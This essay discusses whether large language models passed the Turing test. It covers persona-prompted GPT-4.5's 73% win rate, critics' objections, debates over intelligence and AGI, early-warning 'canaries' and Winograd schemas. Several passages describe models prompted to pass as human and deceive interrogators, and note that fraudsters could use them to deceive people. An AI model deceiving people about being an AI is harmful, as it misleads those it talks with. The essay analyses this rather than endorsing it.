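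Letting judges ask questions turned out to matter a great deal. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues describe a live test in which judges put their own questions to a person and to GPT-3.5-Turbo, and told them apart every time. In nearly all of the study's 72,191 tests, judges only read and could not ask anything, so the study's size should not count for much in deciding whether LLMs pass Turing's game.

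### Whether these results count as passes

Critics can object that the models in Jones and Bergen's studies needed coaching. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, including ELIZA, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that no prompt was necessary. Their reply is convincing as far as the rules go, because Turing wrote of programming computers to play the game well and never asked the machine to work out its own tactics. But the models without a persona were told the goal and still mostly failed, so part of the skill came from the people who wrote and selected the prompts.

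GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% is strange because it means the interrogators were detecting some difference between the machine and the people, but were wrong about which was which. Anyone who reversed every verdict in its games would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen answer that people also differ in how human they seem, and that one real person would often beat another in the same way. They argue that interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of a human and an AI, and that GPT-4.5 fitted the first and avoided the second better than most participants did. That seems right. Turing asked only whether interrogators would choose wrongly "as often", so choosing wrongly more often is still a pass.

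GPT-4.5 would still pass under Turing's comparison, with the Canterbury men as the standard. The men fooled interrogators in 57% of games, which is not significantly different from 50%. GPT-4.5 scored well above 57%, and GPT-5 and LLaMa scored close to it in the 15-minute games. The comparison is rough because the participants were different, but the usual 50% threshold does not seem to have made the test much too easy.

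The human witnesses may have made it easier for GPT-4.5 to pass, since the result of a three-party test depends on the person as well as the machine, and nobody coached the people. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that the witnesses might have equalled GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. People with a strong reason to prove that they are human might also do better than students earning course credit.

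More skilled interrogators would also make the test harder to pass. Turing wanted average people as interrogators, not experts, so using students and online participants follows his design. But Zhang and colleagues found that 33 AI experts were better than other judges at recognising machine-written responses in the language tasks. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts, rewarding interrogators for good judgement, letting them practise with feedback, and running games of an hour or more.

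## 2024 to 2026: what passing showed about the power of AI

With a suitable persona, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and LLaMa could pass as human in short conversations. People disagree about whether this was evidence of intelligence, and about whether it was evidence of AI powerful enough to transform science or the economy. They often treat these as one dispute, because for decades many people assumed that a machine able to pass would be able to do nearly everything else.

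### Whether a pass shows intelligence

Melanie Mitchell, a professor of complexity at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in Communications of the ACM's *Beyond Turing* (2024) that people had taken the test "too literally". She thinks Turing meant the game to help people imagine an intelligent machine rather than as a precise test. She also said that LLMs had not passed it. The three-party results of 2025 made that claim out of date, at least for short games, but they do not affect her point about Turing's purpose.

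The speakers at a Royal Society meeting in October 2025, which marked the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper, agreed that it was time to retire the test, mainly because people are too easy to fool, according to Communications of the ACM's *Why It’s Time to Sunset the Turing Test*. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing had "overestimated the intelligence of human beings". Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, recalled Weizenbaum's shock at how quickly ELIZA could produce delusions in ordinary people. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus conceded that LLMs arguably pass the test, but called them "deeply flawed imitators" that exploit the same weakness. He worried that society was making enormous bets that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close, partly because of the passes.

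Gullibility explains less than the speakers supposed. In a three-party test, an interrogator who finds both witnesses convincing still has to choose one, so gullibility alone only pushes the machine's win rate towards 50%. That could help explain a bare pass such as LLaMa's among the students, but it cannot explain why interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human more often than the real people, yet usually caught ELIZA, the program the ELIZA effect is named after.

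Sarah Dillon, a Cambridge professor, told the meeting that LLMs are just machines for predicting sequences, and that a pass proves only that a machine can imitate some of a person's intellectual operations. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, has a good answer to the point about prediction. He could truthfully say that he was firing neurons when he was also writing an essay, so describing how a machine works does not settle what it can achieve.

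Jones and Bergen think the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, rather than directly measuring its intelligence. In 1950 a lack of intelligence was probably the most obvious sign of a machine, so Turing imagined questions about chess, arithmetic and poetry. Computers have since become good at these tasks, and intelligence alone no longer makes a machine convincing. Jones and Bergen also describe the test as a measure of deception and of "substitutability", meaning whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing.

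The passes show a real command of everyday language, because a program that kept losing track of the conversation would have failed whatever its style. One argument that the models did not win by simple tricks alone is that a machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. This argument is weaker if interrogators decide mainly on style, because a machine with a well-chosen style can then beat most people without being better at anything else.

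In a Nature comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, four other academics at the same university drew the much bolder conclusion that it does (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They sort the evidence into three tiers, as Johnson explains in the university's account. The lowest, the "Turing-test level", requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judged that the best LLMs had reached the first two tiers, and argued that general intelligence does not require perfection, a body or a human way of thinking.

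Even here, the Turing test is only a small part of the evidence. The expert tier would support much the same conclusion without the GPT-4.5 result, which would not be enough by itself.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, objects that it slips from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". The slip matters because people often attach economic expectations to the longer term. OpenAI's 2018 definition, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor quote in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), required systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Chen and colleagues expressly leave profitability out of their account of intelligence, so their conclusion could be correct even if AI is nowhere near transforming the economy.

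Rapaport defends Turing on other grounds. He thinks that whether people take a machine to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is, and he compares the interrogator to a judge in a television cooking competition, whose verdict depends partly on personal taste. He distinguishes credulous interrogators, who have a friendly chat, from incredulous ones, who probe for weaknesses. LLMs satisfy the credulous interrogators, but he thinks they fail many of the 18 requirements he lists for the incredulous ones, which include making plans, revising beliefs and caring about truth. He admits that such a list dates quickly.

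This defence makes the test mostly about people. A pass then helps to predict how the public will treat a machine. This matters because people who take LLMs to be intelligent may also believe what they write, even when it is wrong. When Rapaport searched for the actor David Alan Grier, Google's AI overview confused him with another man of the same name and described him as both a comedian and a professor of science and technology policy.

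*Why I still think Turing's insight matters* (2025), another blog post, takes Turing's broader point to be that we have to judge whether a machine thinks by starting with what it can do. That seems right, but typed conversation is only one of the things a machine can do, so there is good reason to look at what AI achieves in science and at work, and to care less about whether it can pass for a student.

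### Why scores did not track ability

Telling GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person doubled its win rate without making it any better at mathematics, science or programming. The comparison with ELIZA is even stronger evidence against treating the scores as a measure of power. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, although it could translate, summarise documents and write working code, and ELIZA could do none of these things.

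The scores did not distinguish strong LLMs from weaker ones. GPT-5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B had similar win rates in the 15-minute games, although GPT-5 was about a year newer and far better at mathematics and programming. Interrogators probably had little chance to notice the difference, since few in the earlier games had asked about knowledge or reasoning.

A defender of the test can reply that a prompt only brings out an ability the model already has. A student may likewise do badly in an examination without knowing what the examiners want. This is a good reply, but it means that a fail reveals little, as Turing had recognised. The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence* adds that developers now often design LLMs to declare immediately that they are not human, which also makes a fail less informative. A pass shows at least that the model can hold a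 short conversation about as convincingly as a person, but running a company or making a scientific discovery would require far more.

The passes are better evidence about work that mostly requires seeming human. Jones suggested to Communications of the ACM that a Turing test could help check whether people are comfortable talking to a customer service chatbot. Jones and Bergen think models could replace people in the parts of jobs that consist of brief conversations, and that fraudsters could use the models to deceive people. These effects could be large but still fall far short of another industrial revolution.

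### From the pass to the Riemann hypothesis

Jones and Bergen released the GPT-4.5 result in March 2025. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. The proof is a good candidate for the superhuman tier in the Nature comment, published nine months earlier. People who took the pass as a warning that AI would soon be very powerful were therefore right, although it is less clear that they had a good reason to think so.

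The LLMs' pass may have been an early sign that they would be useful in research. Eugene Goostman relied on prepared answers, and nobody could have extended it to mathematics. LLMs could converse about almost anything, and this general command of language may have been a foundation for mathematical reasoning. If so, the test let ordinary people see the breadth of LLMs' ability shortly before it mattered in research.

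Alternatively, the pass may have preceded the proof only because AI was improving quickly at many things, in which case almost any milestone it reached in early 2025 would have done the same. The pass is also not a very useful warning, because the length of the warning depends on which pass one counts. The proof came 20 months after the three-party result, more than two years after GPT-4's two-party result, and more than 12 years after the announcement about Eugene.

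Two events in sequence cannot show whether passing the test is linked to ability in mathematics and science, but other evidence could. Researchers could give many models the best available persona and see whether their win rates predict how well they and their successors do in those subjects. They would need to compare models of similar size and date, since otherwise both scores might just be rising over time. Researchers could also train a model heavily on mathematics and very little on conversation. If it proved theorems as well as other models but could not pass as human under any prompt, learning to pass was not a necessary step. For now, the near-tie between LLaMa and GPT-5 suggests that the link is weak, though two models are far too few to be confident.

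The proof is also a problem for some of the test's critics. Marcus and Dillon had good reasons to think that fooling people proves little, but that does not mean the machines that fool them are weak. François Chollet, a Google engineer, also told Communications of the ACM in 2024 that LLMs were "100% about memorization" and could not adapt. That is hard to reconcile with AI finding proofs that nobody had written down.

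### Canaries and alarms

Some researchers had already doubted that the Turing test would give a useful warning. In a 2020 essay in MIT Technology Review, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed "canaries", achievements that would warn people that AI far beyond human ability was near, as the birds warned coal miners of bad air. His canaries were AI that formulates its own learning problems, self-driving cars that match human drivers, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test. He excluded the full test because he thought that a pass would mean human-level AI had already arrived. *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises his view that by then it would be too late. *Response to Oren Etzioni's How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the essay with replies.

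Etzioni was right to exclude the test, but apparently for the wrong reason. The test was much easier than he had assumed, at least when it lasted five minutes. GPT-4.5 passed it without being able to do the job of his AI doctor, which would have to interview patients, consult colleagues and handle unexpected complications.

Etzioni thought there would be "ample time" to design safeguards after one of his canaries died. The LessWrong post objected that people who wait for any of these warnings before they prepare may not have enough time if human-level AI follows soon after.

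*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a more systematic way of choosing early warning signs. Experts would list the milestones on the way to some transformative event, map which depend on which, and select those that make many others possible. Multi-layered learning, for example, arguably made fast progress possible in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. The Turing test looks like a poor warning sign by this standard, because few other achievements depend on a machine's ability to pass as human. Natural language understanding, which the paper mentions as a faculty worth watching, looks much better. Somebody who followed this method could have started paying attention to LLMs well before one was given a persona for a Turing test.

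In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued that no event before AGI would work like a fire alarm, which makes it socially acceptable to leave the building. He wrote that important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to scientists. A reader on MetaFilter replied that AI had the opposite problem, since people had been calling it ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive.

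The reaction to the passes fits Yudkowsky's argument fairly well. Writing before the three-party results, Pantsar (2025) observed in *Intelligence is not deception* that reports of programs passing had had relatively little effect, although virtually every AI textbook discusses the test. The experts at the Royal Society responded to GPT-4.5's pass by proposing to retire the test. But this is only weak evidence that people would ignore a good alarm, because the experts had sound reasons to think the test was a faulty one.

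Narayanan and Kapoor question whether there will be any sudden change that an alarm could warn of. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapons, which were impossible to overlook and had immediate effects. Electricity and computing took decades to spread through the economy, and they expect the same of AI because businesses have to develop products, train workers and reorganise. This argument is strong for most of the economy but weaker for pure mathematics, where a proof is finished once someone has checked it and no industry has to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI able to improve itself rapidly would be an exception worth watching for. Toner (2026), in *The term AGI is almost useless*, similarly recommends naming a specific milestone, such as fully automated AI research, and explaining why it would change things.

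Forecasting questions need specific milestones, but a specific milestone can still be a poor guide to how powerful AI is. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on "human-machine intelligence parity" that relies on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such targets encourage developers to build systems that beat the test without being useful. Another Metaculus question is whether a computer will pass the strict Turing test in Kurzweil and Kapor's bet. The conditions are clear, but nobody has won the bet yet, even though AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, so anyone relying on that pass to show when AI had become powerful would still be waiting.

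### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed replacing the Turing test with Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about ambiguous words. According to Physics World's *The Turing Test 2.0*, he thought that tests like Turing's encourage machines that act without thinking, and so distract researchers from real intelligence. In the puzzle "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. These puzzles avoid several of the Turing test's faults, because a machine gains nothing by being charming or misspelling words, and nobody has to decide whether it seems human.

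Etzioni tried a similar sentence on Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which could not answer. He wrote that when AI cannot understand the word "it", "it's hard to believe it is poised to take over the world". A commenter on the LessWrong response pointed out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had already raised the best score for a language model from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for people. By the end of 2019, before Etzioni's essay appeared, researchers had nearly closed that gap, raising language models' scores above 90% by training them further on similar puzzles.

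The Winograd schemas had correct answers and no gullible interrogators, but machines still solved them in a way that Levesque, their designer, had not expected. He thought that solving them would require common sense about things like trophies and suitcases. The models learned from huge amounts of text instead, and people disagree about how much common sense they acquired. Kapor had made a similar mistake about conversation when he argued that a machine could not learn enough about human life by reading. Another LessWrong commenter thought the schemas' narrow format made them easier to target, and would have been more impressed by a machine that passed a Turing test with an expert interrogator.

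### Changing standards

Without clear rules for the Turing test, people could not always agree even on whether a machine had passed. In 2024 Mitchell said that LLMs had not passed, while Jones and Bergen reported that GPT-4 had passed their two-party version. Both claims were defensible because they referred to different tests. Rapaport argues that there are only various Turing-like tests, and that it is better to ask whether a system consistently passes many of them with many judges.

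The test's difficulty also changes as people learn about AI. Jones and Bergen think the results might change quickly, because verdicts depend on what interrogators expect of humans and machines. A persona that was convincing in 2025 may give the machine away once enough people have seen it.

People's standards for intelligence change too. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports a friend's suggestion that most people in 1995 would have considered today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. Some changes in standards are reasonable. If a machine passes without an ability that everyone thought was necessary, people have learned that the test doesn't require that ability, and they should think less of the test. But if they raise the standard after every success and never say what would satisfy them, nothing AI does could change their minds.
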